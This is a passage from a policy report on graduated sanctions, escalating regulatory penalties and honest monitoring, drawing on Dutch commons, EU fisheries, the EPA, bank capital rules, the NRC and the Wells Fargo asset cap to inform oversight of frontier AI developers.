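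Under Coevorden's rule, owners had time to put things right and lost their animals only if they ignored two chances to do so. At Exel the fine rose with both the number of surplus sheep and repetition, since ten surplus sheep cost ten times as much as one and a second offence doubled the rate. Raalterwoold's fine stopped rising at 12 gulden, so a commoner to whom the manure was worth more than that, after allowing for the chance of escaping notice, could go on paying indefinitely.

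The money fines at Exel and Raalterwoold rise slowly. The second is two or three times the first, and the highest stated fine is six times the first. Doubling or tripling the fine would make almost no difference to the developer in the skipped-test example, whose later losses had to be about 277 times its first fine to deter it. Fines that rise as slowly as these Dutch ones can deter only if the first fine is almost enough on its own, which again requires neighbours to notice most breaches.

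Raalterwoold punished monitors who failed to report an offence more heavily than the offender. A rule of 1704 fined anyone who cut sods or grazed sheep inside the boundary markers 2 goudgulden, and it fined sworn members who didn't report the offence four times as much. Few modern proposals for auditors penalize a failure to report so directly.

### Fisheries

Lobster fishers in Maine enforce harbour territories that state law does not recognise. Someone who sets traps in another harbour's waters usually gets a warning first, such as a knot tied in the buoy rope, and loses gear only if the traps stay. The fishers hold no hearing before cutting traps, and cutting them is a crime, so anyone wrongly accused must either retaliate or call the police. The Maine lobster catch has grown greatly since the 1980s, but warmer water, fewer cod and legal limits on lobster size could each account for much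 of the increase.

Under a schedule of sanctions in European Union law that took effect in 2012, a fishing licence received three to seven points for each serious infringement, on top of any fine. The authorities suspended the licence for two months at 18 points, four months at 36, eight months at 54 and a year at 72. At 90 points they withdrew it permanently. They deleted all points after three years without another serious infringement, which gave licence holders a way back to good standing that many graduated sanction schemes lack.

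Even a boat that committed only seven-point infringements would keep its licence until inspectors had proved three of them. If inspectors proved one in five, the boat would have committed about fifteen by then, so points suit offences that fish stocks can withstand that many times.

The EU also applies graduated sanctions to whole countries. A state that fails to control illegal fishing can receive a yellow card, which is a formal warning, and then a red card, which bars its catch from the European market. Thailand received a yellow card in April 2015 and rewrote its fisheries law the same year, and the EU lifted the card in January 2019. It is unclear from one case how much the card contributed to the reforms. The warning did Thailand little direct harm, but it mattered because the country's exports were at risk. It was also a threat by a large buyer against a seller, which is very different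 from one irrigator reporting another.

### What 77 cases show

A single case can't show whether graduated sanctions make a commons more likely to last, because that requires comparing successes with failures. Cox and colleagues searched databases and then followed citations to collect 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They drew 77 cases from the detailed studies, each a community or group of communities managing one resource. They marked a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term management and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. They also recorded whether each of Ostrom's principles was present or absent, leaving a blank where the author did not make this clear.

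For each principle, the table gives results for the cases with enough information. The last column is phi, a measure of association that is 0 when a principle is equally common in successes and failures and 1 when it is present in every success and absent from every failure.

| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 0.69 |
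| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 0.31 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 0.63 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |
| Users take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 0.47 |
| Monitors present and active | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 0.59 |
| Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 0.40 |
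| Cheap, quick conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 0.43 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.31 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.26 |

The counts determine phi. Cox and colleagues printed 0.74 for local conditions and 0.63 for proportional benefits, but these values do not match their counts, so the table gives recalculated values for those two rows.

Graduated sanctions were present in 76 percent of the successes and 37 percent of the failures, a real but moderate difference. Four successful communities lacked them, and seven failed communities had them. The difference was much larger for accountable monitors, which were present in 93 percent of the successes and 11 percent of the failures. The presence of monitors alone is a weaker sign of success, because ten of the 28 failures also had them. A comparison of two forests in Nepal suggests why accountability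 matters. In one, households paid and supervised the guards, who kept timber cutting under control. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, and by the end of the study villagers were cutting too much.

Only 36 of the 77 cases had usable information on graduated sanctions, and only 38 had it on accountable monitors, including nine failures. Results from samples this small are sensitive to how the coders read a few ambiguous descriptions. If they had marked two of the 13 successes with graduated sanctions as lacking them, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance would rise from about 2 percent to about 9 percent.

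An earlier version of the review, by the same team, shows how much the coding can matter. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009) used 112 studies and a looser method, and found 40 observations that supported graduated sanctions and eight that did not. The 2010 review found 25 that did and 11 that did not, so the ratio fell from 5 to about 2.3. For accountable monitors, the earlier version found 49 in support and five against, and the 2010 review found 35 and three, a slight rise in the ratio. The finding about monitors was much less affected by the change of method than the one about sanctions.

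Selection bias is harder to correct. Researchers write about commons that somebody has noticed, and a scheme that collapsed within a year leaves little to study. The coders also followed each author's judgement of success, and an author who admires Ostrom may find her principles wherever a commons is thriving. There is some reassurance on this last point, because the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as strongly as the 60 that did, averaging 3.97 and 3.60 respectively on a five-point scale.

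Cause and effect may also be reversed. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India, where those with a guard were in worse condition than those without. The researchers concluded that villagers hired guards and imposed more fines because their forests were already in trouble. This would make enforcement look less useful than it is. Graduated sanctions, however, could well look more useful than they are, because a community whose members get along can more easily forgive a first offence, while a badly divided one may be unable to agree on any penalty.

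The table also cannot separate the effect of one principle from that of another. Cox and colleagues analysed each principle alone because too few cases reported on all of them, and a community that supervises its guards carefully probably also takes care over its fines. In a study of three forest communities in Maharashtra, all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one enforced them strictly.

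### Commons that lasted without graduated sanctions

De Moor and colleagues approached the question from the other end. They took 24 historical commons, ten in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and seven in England, and counted what the commoners wrote into their rules over the centuries. To qualify, a common had to have lasted at least 180 years and recorded new or renewed rules in at least three of them. (The average lifespan they give for the English commons is 154 years, so they can't have applied the first test strictly.)

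Many rules had no penalty. Only 42 percent of the Dutch rule-making entries and 45 percent of the Spanish ones carried a sanction, compared with 79 percent of the English. De Moor and colleagues put graduated sanctions at 7 percent in the Netherlands, 1 percent in Spain and zero in England, but do not say whether these are shares of all rules or only of rules with a sanction. About one Dutch sanction in six was graduated if the figures cover all rules (0.07 ÷ 0.42), and about one in 14 if they cover only rules with a sanction. Either way, most commons that survived for centuries seldom wrote graduated sanctions down.

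A narrower definition of graduated sanctions explains part of the gap between this result and Ostrom's. De Moor and colleagues counted a sanction as graduated if it rose with the number or severity of offences. They had a separate category, differentiated sanctions, for penalties that depended on the circumstances or on who the offender was, such as a higher fine at night or for an official. These made up 27 percent in Spain. Ostrom's principle allows for context, so it would cover many of them. The difference in definition doesn't explain the result for England, where both figures are zero.

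The penalties in written rules also differ from those that people paid. Castellón's officials were lenient, which a count of by-laws would not show. De Moor and colleagues acknowledge that informal punishments left no trace in the archives.

They attribute the national pattern to self-government. Dutch and Spanish commoners largely made their own rules, understood the reasons for them and needed fewer threats. English commoners, who lived under manor courts, had less say in their rules, and over time almost every new English rule came with a penalty. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three countries that differed in many other ways. The sample also contains no commons that failed early, so it cannot show whether graduated sanctions help a common to survive. It does show that a common can last for centuries with few graduated sanctions in its written rules.

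The Dutch commoners were more likely to attach a penalty to a rule if it concerned peat or another resource below the soil, which does not grow back. In Coevorden, the common that used graduated sanctions most, a quarter of these sanctions dealt with unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches, all of which De Moor and colleagues regard as immediate threats to crops or livestock. Commoners evidently thought that graduated sanctions could work for urgent problems if the next step came quickly, which at Coevorden meant after eight days.

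### Two laboratory experiments

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports an experiment in which players shared a resource and could punish one another. Punishment depended on the offender's record in some games and was strict in others, and players either chose the type of sanction or had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions sustained cooperation better in the long term, and the results partly supported letting players choose. Because the experiment changed the schedule of sanctions while holding everything else fixed, it is the most direct evidence here on whether the schedule itself makes a difference, though the players were dividing a resource in a laboratory rather than running companies.

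DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues studied how people learn to punish well in *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024). They divided 288 students into 72 groups of four. Each group harvested tokens worth 2 cents each from a shared screen, where the tokens grew back unless players took them too fast. A group that waited and harvested carefully could collect about 548 tokens in a round, while one that started taking tokens immediately got about 232. At certain stages, players could pay 2 cents to fine another player 4 cents.

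In some groups, members began with three rounds in which they could fine one another but not talk, and many of their fines were spiteful. All groups had three rounds with both fines and a chat window. Half of the groups also received instructions, based on Ostrom's principle, to discuss whether and why to use fines, let the punisher and the punished each explain themselves, and settle disputes civilly.

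During the rounds with chat, groups with these instructions collected a median of 398 tokens and groups without them 348. The gap was widest among groups that had started with silent fining, at 421 tokens with the instructions and 352 without. Seven of the 12 instructed groups with this history agreed on a system of fines, compared with one of the 13 uninstructed groups. Six of those 13 reached no agreement about enforcement. Cooperation persisted in the next three rounds, after DeCaro and colleagues removed both the fines and the chat.

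The best results in the last round of chat came from groups that agreed to punish together. If three players fine the fourth, the offender loses 12 cents and each punisher only 2, and it is hard to take revenge on three people. But the groups chose this arrangement themselves, and more cooperative groups may have been more likely to think of it. DeCaro and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, so the evidence is stronger for hearings than for joint punishment. Every fine was the same size, so the experiment did not test whether rising fines work better than flat ones.

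The result supports giving AI developers a hearing before penalising them, particularly after a dispute about an earlier penalty. It is also a reason to let developers make mistakes in enforcing minor rules, such as reporting formats, before asking them to help enforce serious ones.

### Mutual dependence

Small penalties worked in these places among people who needed one another. Cox and colleagues cite an argument by the political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor that the communities in Ostrom's successful cases were all made up of "mutually vulnerable actors", which explains why they could follow the principles. A farmer who steals water in June relies on the neighbours' restraint in July. A fine of a few pennies shows the farmer that the neighbours have seen the theft, and the farmer fears their response rather than the fine.

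Other studies in the review support this indirectly. In a comparison of 48 irrigation communities in southern India, cooperation was weaker in those with closer links to towns and markets, and several researchers found that shared management was more robust where people depended more on the resource. People with another source of income have less to lose from their neighbours' disapproval.

Frontier developers are near equals in that none can easily overpower the others, and they have the expertise to judge one another's conduct. But they depend on investors, customers and governments much more than on one another. A small fine among them would matter as much as it did in Castellón only if they shared something that a rule-breaker could not do without, such as warnings about attacks on their systems.

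Even then, the evidence would cover only visible, survivable lapses such as late reports, because the offences in these records were grazing too many sheep, stealing water and leaving fences unmended. None of these commons started with a small penalty for a single act that could destroy the resource. When the five men of Mula threatened the main canal, the judges imposed penalties far above the cap.

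It is also uncertain whether any of this works on a larger scale. Cox and colleagues did not study large systems, but they named the principles that seemed most likely to apply to them: proportional costs and benefits, conflict resolution, nested institutions and participation in making the rules. Their list did not include graduated sanctions or monitoring.

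## Escalating enforcement against large firms

Companies rarely depend on their neighbours' goodwill as irrigators do, so governments have to impose the later penalties. American regulators have built systems of escalating penalties for factories, banks and nuclear reactors. These systems work quite well where the regulator can accept the consequences of imposing the highest penalty, and much less well otherwise.

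### From inspection to high-priority violator

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act with a scheme much like Harrington's, but with three groups of firms instead of two. State agencies do much of the enforcement, and the EPA's regional offices step in when a state does too little.

Regulators inspect every plant regularly. If an inspection or the plant's own report reveals a breach, the plant becomes a violator, and regulators inspect it more often and may fine it. They set the fine according to the harm the breach did or could have done and the money the plant saved by not complying, then adjust it for the plant's record and ability to pay. A plant with an especially serious breach, or with repeated ones, becomes a high-priority violator and faces still more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. To leave this status, the plant must resolve every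 outstanding violation, including those too minor to have put it there.

Blundell and colleagues describe an oil refinery in Texas that went through all these steps. In 2011 a valve that should have been open was closed, a pipeline leaked benzene, and the refinery became a high-priority violator. When it had a minor release the next year, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. More releases and fines followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, and it returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

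The table shows quarterly averages for plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013.

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, including quarters with none | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

On average, high-priority violators pay 13 times as much as regular violators, because their fines are about four times as common and three times as large. Some of this difference may be due to worse breaches rather than escalation.

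The EPA's main threat is a status that costs a plant money every quarter until it makes repairs, which is the kind of loss that V has to include in Harrington's model. Plants have good reason to believe this threat, since 4.2 percent held the status at some point in the seven years. Courts also seldom interfere. Blundell and colleagues cite a finding that plants successfully contest fewer than 4 percent of fines. The system does not depend on a threat of closure. Bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure all limit the EPA's fines, and Blundell and colleagues note that the agency would lose political support if it drove plants out of business over small infractions.

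The EPA itself can weaken the system, however. It used to keep a watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to make repairs. After reporters obtained and published the list, local politicians and campaigners pressured the plants. In 2014 the EPA abolished the list and narrowed the criteria for high-priority status.

### What escalation is worth

The EPA has never run a comparable system without escalation, so nobody can directly observe the effect of escalation. Blundell and colleagues estimated it with a model based on 107,705 plants and more than 2.3 million quarterly records.

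In the model, a plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control, comparing the cost with the inspections, fines and loss of standing it expects if it does nothing. The regulator inspects and fines at the rates found in the data. Blundell and colleagues inferred the costs that would explain the plants' decisions. In the simplest version, an investment was as costly to a plant as $480,000 in fines, and a quarter as a high-priority violator was as costly as a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines.

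A typical high-priority violator therefore lost about $19,000 a quarter ($8,050 + $10,900). At that rate, its losses would take more than six years to equal the cost of the investment, which may be why only 17.5 percent of these plants invested in any given quarter. But the pressure to invest increases over time, because fines become more likely as unresolved violations accumulate.

Blundell and colleagues then simulated a system without escalation, in which all violators faced the same schedule of fines and high-priority status imposed no burden of its own. They estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines were held constant. To hold damage constant instead, the regulator would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. These are predictions from an estimated model, and no regulator has tested them.

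An earlier version of the paper, with slightly different totals, estimates that without escalation the share of plants in high-priority status would rise from 1.3 to 30 percent, because many plants would find it cheaper to stay out of compliance. The estimated increase in damage is imprecise, as the standard error in that version implies that damage could rise by about 30 to 290 percent.

The result also depends on plants having different costs. When Blundell and colleagues assumed equal costs for all plants, damage rose by only 21 percent. Escalation is valuable mainly because plants that can comply cheaply do so while fines are low, so the regulator needs heavy fines only for the rest. Iwasa and Lee's argument for graduated punishment also depends on such differences. With only six frontier developers, a regulator could probably learn each one's circumstances directly, and so would gain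 less from using escalating fines to sort them.

Steeper escalation would achieve little. Doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced simulated damage by less than 3 percent. Charging every violator for the full harm of its extra pollution would cut damage by 13 percent, but it would raise the average fine from $300 to $54,760 per plant per quarter. The case for escalation thus depends on regulators being reluctant or unable to impose fines that large.

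Breaches in this model are again accidental, so the estimates measure how well escalation gets firms to fix problems such as security gaps, not whether it deters deliberate breaches.

### More inspections in Gujarat

Escalation also requires inspectors to find the serious violators. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose where to go.

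Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because officials found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits they chose themselves. When officials used their own judgement, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the trial, inspections assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

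The threefold difference, like the estimates for the EPA, comes from a model, but the small effect of the extra inspections was measured in an experiment. That result suggests that the number of visits is a poor measure of a monitoring scheme. Officials did well despite poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

An AI regulator could easily visit six companies, but it would struggle to choose which of the thousands of test runs, internal messages and security logs to examine at each one. A random sample would probably miss a single falsified result, whereas an inspector with a tip from an employee would know where to look.

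### Capital thresholds for banks

Discretion also lets officials put off unpleasant decisions. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed American bank regulators for acting too late. In 1991 Congress created prompt corrective action, a set of rules that requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed thresholds. Capital is roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The table gives the thresholds in force during the 2008 crisis.

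| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Stricter measures, which can include replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

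A bank's category also depends on two other ratios, which account for the riskiness of its assets. A bank that falls short on any one ratio drops to the lower category. The last threshold uses a narrower definition of capital.

The 2008 crisis was the first severe test of the rules. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress, examined the results. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the 4 percent threshold or its equivalents. Of these, 270 failed, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rules.

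Congress wanted the rules to protect the insurance fund, but all 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for banks that failed without triggering the rules. After accounting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had triggered the rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

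This comparison leaves out banks that held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Officials told GAO that many did, and this preventive effect may be the rules' greatest benefit. The rules also gave state regulators a reason to close failing banks when others were pressing them to wait.

The main weakness was that banks crossed the thresholds too late. A bank's capital falls only after it recognises its losses, and its loans may have been going bad for a year or more by then. In early 2008, loans with overdue payments made up 4.5 percent of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1.3 percent at healthy banks. Nearly half of the banks that triggered the rules and failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less when they failed.

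An AI regulator that waited for reported incidents would face a similar delay. By the time a model has caused serious harm, the developer may have been skipping tests for months. Earlier signs, such as a shrinking safety team or a growing number of exceptions to internal rules, are harder to measure and easier to explain away.

### Discretion and automatic triggers

GAO recommended adding earlier triggers based on other signs of trouble, but earlier triggers cause more false alarms. GAO used a statistical model to estimate banks' risk of failing within the next year. The average was about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering the rules and 3 percent for healthy banks. If those estimates were accurate, intervening at every bank with a 20 percent risk would disturb four banks that would have survived the year for each one that would have failed.

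Automatic triggers can also make things worse. Some representatives GAO interviewed thought the prospect of closure scared off investors who might have rescued a troubled bank. An industry group complained that the rules deepen recessions by making banks preserve capital when they most need to use it. An official with discretion could take a temporary shock into account, and experience in Gujarat suggests that officials often know relevant facts that a formula leaves out.

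But the crisis also showed that regulators often did not use their discretion to act early. They had the power to act before capital fell, and they usually knew which banks were in trouble. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or triggered the rules. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) again called on regulators to fix weaknesses in how they escalate their concerns.

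Discretion seems to work better for choosing where to inspect than for deciding whether to act on the findings. A regulator could let inspectors follow their suspicions but still fix a minimum response to each kind of finding. For AI developers, the triggers for these responses could be events that are hard to dispute, such as a missed deadline or a release without a required test. Whether a model was too dangerous to release is a matter of judgement, and no single number comparable to a bank's capital ratio would settle it.

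### The reactor action matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a system in 2000 that combines fixed responses with some discretion. NRC staff assign a colour to each problem inspectors find at a reactor, usually based on how much it raises the yearly probability of core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. Operators also report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which are colour-coded too. The NRC's inspections are separate from the operators' own peer reviews.

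The action matrix sets the NRC's response to these colours. A reactor with only green results is in the first of five columns and gets routine inspections. One or two white results move it to the second column and bring an extra inspection. A yellow result moves it to the third, where the inspection is broader. A red result, or serious problems that persist, moves it to the fourth, where it gets a long review of how the whole plant is run. In the fifth column, the NRC does not allow the reactor to operate. Operators pay for the inspectors' time, so each step costs them more even before any fine.

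Because the colours measure risk, one red finding sends a reactor with a perfect record straight to the fourth column. The matrix thus avoids the main danger of starting with mild sanctions, which is that a first offence may be grave. NRC managers can depart from the prescribed response, but they must document their reasons and get approval from the agency's most senior staff official, which makes it harder to stop the escalation quietly.

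The system can respond only to problems that somebody has found, and officials can hesitate to classify them. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had looked healthy under the matrix. NRC staff had suspected cracks at reactors of this type and drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

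Davis-Besse then stayed closed for two years, so operators had reason to take the threat of closure seriously. No reactor entered the matrix's fifth column in its first two decades, but the threat remained credible because the country had about 100 reactors and could manage without any one of them.

### Firms too important to close

Threatening to close a whole company is harder, because the threat is believable only if the regulator would still prefer to carry it out after a breach. Suppose that closing an AI developer would cost the public $100 billion, because hospitals, businesses and government offices rely on its models, and that leaving it open risks $20 billion of harm. The regulator will leave it open, and the developer can foresee this.

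A milder penalty may deter a developer more than a harsher one if the developer thinks it is more likely to be imposed. If closure would cost the developer $1 trillion but the developer sees only a one-in-1,000 chance of it, the expected cost is $1 billion. A restriction that would cost $50 billion and that the developer considers 50 percent likely has an expected cost of $25 billion.

Bank regulation shows how a firm's size can change enforcement. Regulators closed hundreds of small banks in the financial crisis, and the median bank that failed after triggering the capital rules had $263 million in assets. But the government gave emergency help to some large banks because regulators feared that their failure would damage confidence in the financial system. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely to get assistance or extra time.

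Regulators can close even very large firms. They closed Washington Mutual, which had about $307 billion in assets, in September 2008, and JPMorgan Chase immediately took over its branches and deposits, so customers could keep using their accounts. The threat to close a frontier developer would be more believable if its customers could switch to another company's models in a few days, or if the government had arranged in advance for someone else to run its services.

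### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

The Federal Reserve limited the growth of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, as an alternative to closing it. Managers had set sales quotas so demanding that employees opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million, a trivial sum for a bank of its size. After more abuses came to light, the Federal Reserve announced the limit in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

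The order barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. Every director had to sign the order. ThinkAdvisor (2018) reported that officials called the sanction unprecedented and that the bank would replace four directors that year.

The Federal Reserve could credibly threaten to keep the cap in place for years because customers lost little while it was in force, but it was expensive for Wells Fargo. According to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast as the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets. At the bank's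 average rate of profit in 2025, those assets would have earned nearly $4 billion a year. By comparison, penalties and customer compensation for the unauthorised accounts totalled more than $5 billion, according to *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* in National Mortgage News.

The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after it and outside reviewers had assessed the bank's improvements, but left the rest of the order in force. The bank had to show that the improvements were effective before the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order the following March. Lifting the restrictions in stages gave the bank a reason to keep improving after it could grow again.

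The cap's contribution to the improvement is harder to judge. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited the bank's management and board as well as strict supervision, and no similar bank went through the same scandal without a cap. Even with the cap, the repairs took most of a decade. In 2024, while it was still in force, another regulator found deficiencies in the bank's controls against money laundering.

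Politics may have affected the timing. National Mortgage News reports that most of the 12 enforcement actions the bank exited ended after President Trump's second term began, seven of them within five months of 2025. But Barr, whom President Biden had appointed, agreed that the bank had met the standard for lifting the cap. Regulators retreated more clearly on penalties for individual managers. In 2025, a regulator that had sought $18.5 million from three former executives settled for $150,000 in total, which weakens the threat of personal liability for managers who put growth ahead of compliance.

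The cap has since become a model for other cases. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering charges in 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, limited its two American subsidiaries to $434 billion in assets. TD would also need permission to open branches or offer new products, according to Fortune (2024). If the bank misses its deadlines, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7 percent, or about $30 billion (OCC, 2024). Wells Fargo's order had no such step between a freeze and closure.

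American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* traced the cap on TD Bank's assets to a policy announced in 2023 under which the OCC would consider growth limits for banks that left known problems unfixed. The policy gives no precise trigger for these limits, which weakens their deterrent effect. A column in American Banker objected that it is unclear how, when and why a regulator might impose a cap.

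For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a ban on training or releasing more capable models while its existing services continued. This would hurt a developer much sooner than a freeze on growth hurts a bank. Wells Fargo remained profitable for seven years without growing, but a frontier developer that stopped advancing for even one year might never catch up. A freeze of a few weeks could therefore be a serious penalty, and a regulator could extend it month by month. The government might hesitate to impose a long freeze if it feared falling behind foreign rivals.

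A freeze would also be harder to check. Banks report their assets every quarter in audited accounts, whereas a developer could train a model in rented data centres abroad or describe a new model as an update to an old one. And a freeze would not stop harm a firm is already causing. If a model already in use were dangerous, the regulator would have to order the developer to withdraw it. Withdrawing one model is more like shutting down one reactor than closing a bank, and the threat is more credible if customers can fall back on an older version.

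## How monitors are kept honest

No fine or freeze can follow a breach until somebody notices it and reports it truthfully. Checking carefully takes effort, and a monitor who reports truthfully can lose a friend or a client. Monitors who lack a reason to check carefully and report truthfully will file clean reports whatever the companies do.

### Fines for silence

The commoners of Raalterwoold used the threat of a large fine to keep monitors honest. Under their rule of 1704, a sworn member who kept silent about an offence was fined four times as much as the offender, which made bribery harder. An offender facing a fine of 2 goudgulden would offer a bribe of at most 2, while the sworn member risked a fine of 8, so he should have refused whenever the chance of exposure was above one in four. If the two fines had been equal, a bribe of 2 would have been worth taking unless exposure was certain.

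Someone still has to catch monitors who don't report offences. In *Controlling the commoners*, Van Weeren and De Moor describe how Raalterwoold and three other Dutch commons handled this. People who reported an offence often received a share of the fine, and a Raalterwoold rule of 1445 let ordinary commoners impound stray animals if the sworn members refused.

Threats against the officers seem to have had limited effect. In 1679 Exel set a fine of half a barrel of beer for officers who kept quiet about certain offences. In the Dunsborger Hattemer common, almost every set of rules from 1686 on required officers to enforce the rules strictly or face dismissal, and van Weeren and De Moor take this repetition as a sign that the threat wasn't working. Fining monitors only for silence also gives nervous ones a reason to report every doubtful case, which produces more false alarms.

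### Community monitors in six countries

An organiser can also pay people to monitor. The evidence linking accountable monitors to lasting commons comes largely from communities that set up monitoring themselves, and these may have been better organised to begin with. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* by randomly assigning monitoring to 400 communities and comparing them with 347 others.

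| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
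| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

According to Purohit's brief of the same title, local partners, usually non-governmental organisations, trained selected residents to check the water or forest and paid them to file monthly or quarterly reports. Other residents learned the results from fliers or meetings, and in most of the countries a body that managed the resource also received them.

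In five countries, at least 80 percent of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell over the year. Purohit suggests that the local partners were less present there and that the measuring instruments did not suit every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes the programme as carefully run and attributes the low uptake more to conditions in the communities. Monitoring was less likely to take hold where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, and where there were physical barriers. Groundwater, like activity inside an AI company, is also harder to see and measure than a felled tree.

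Across the six trials, monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it, all by modest amounts. The reductions were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of damaging behaviour and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, which the researchers attribute to differences in the institutions already in place.

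The elements common to the trials included no new penalty, so the fall in use came from information, helped by whatever penalties the communities already had. Publishing audit findings about AI developers might similarly change some behaviour before any law imposes fines based on those findings, but these results give no reason to expect a large change.

The trials show more about getting monitors to work than about getting them to tell the truth, because monitors were paid for reporting whether or not their reports were accurate. Evidence on monitoring officials is also mixed. A review published by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019) covered 15 studies and found that community monitoring can reduce corruption and increase use of health services, but found no significant effect on school enrolment.

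### The auditor trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether monitors report truthfully comes from Gujarat, where the written rules for auditing polluting plants looked strict. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent the results to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

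The plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested new audit rules over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

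Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called backchecks. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor.

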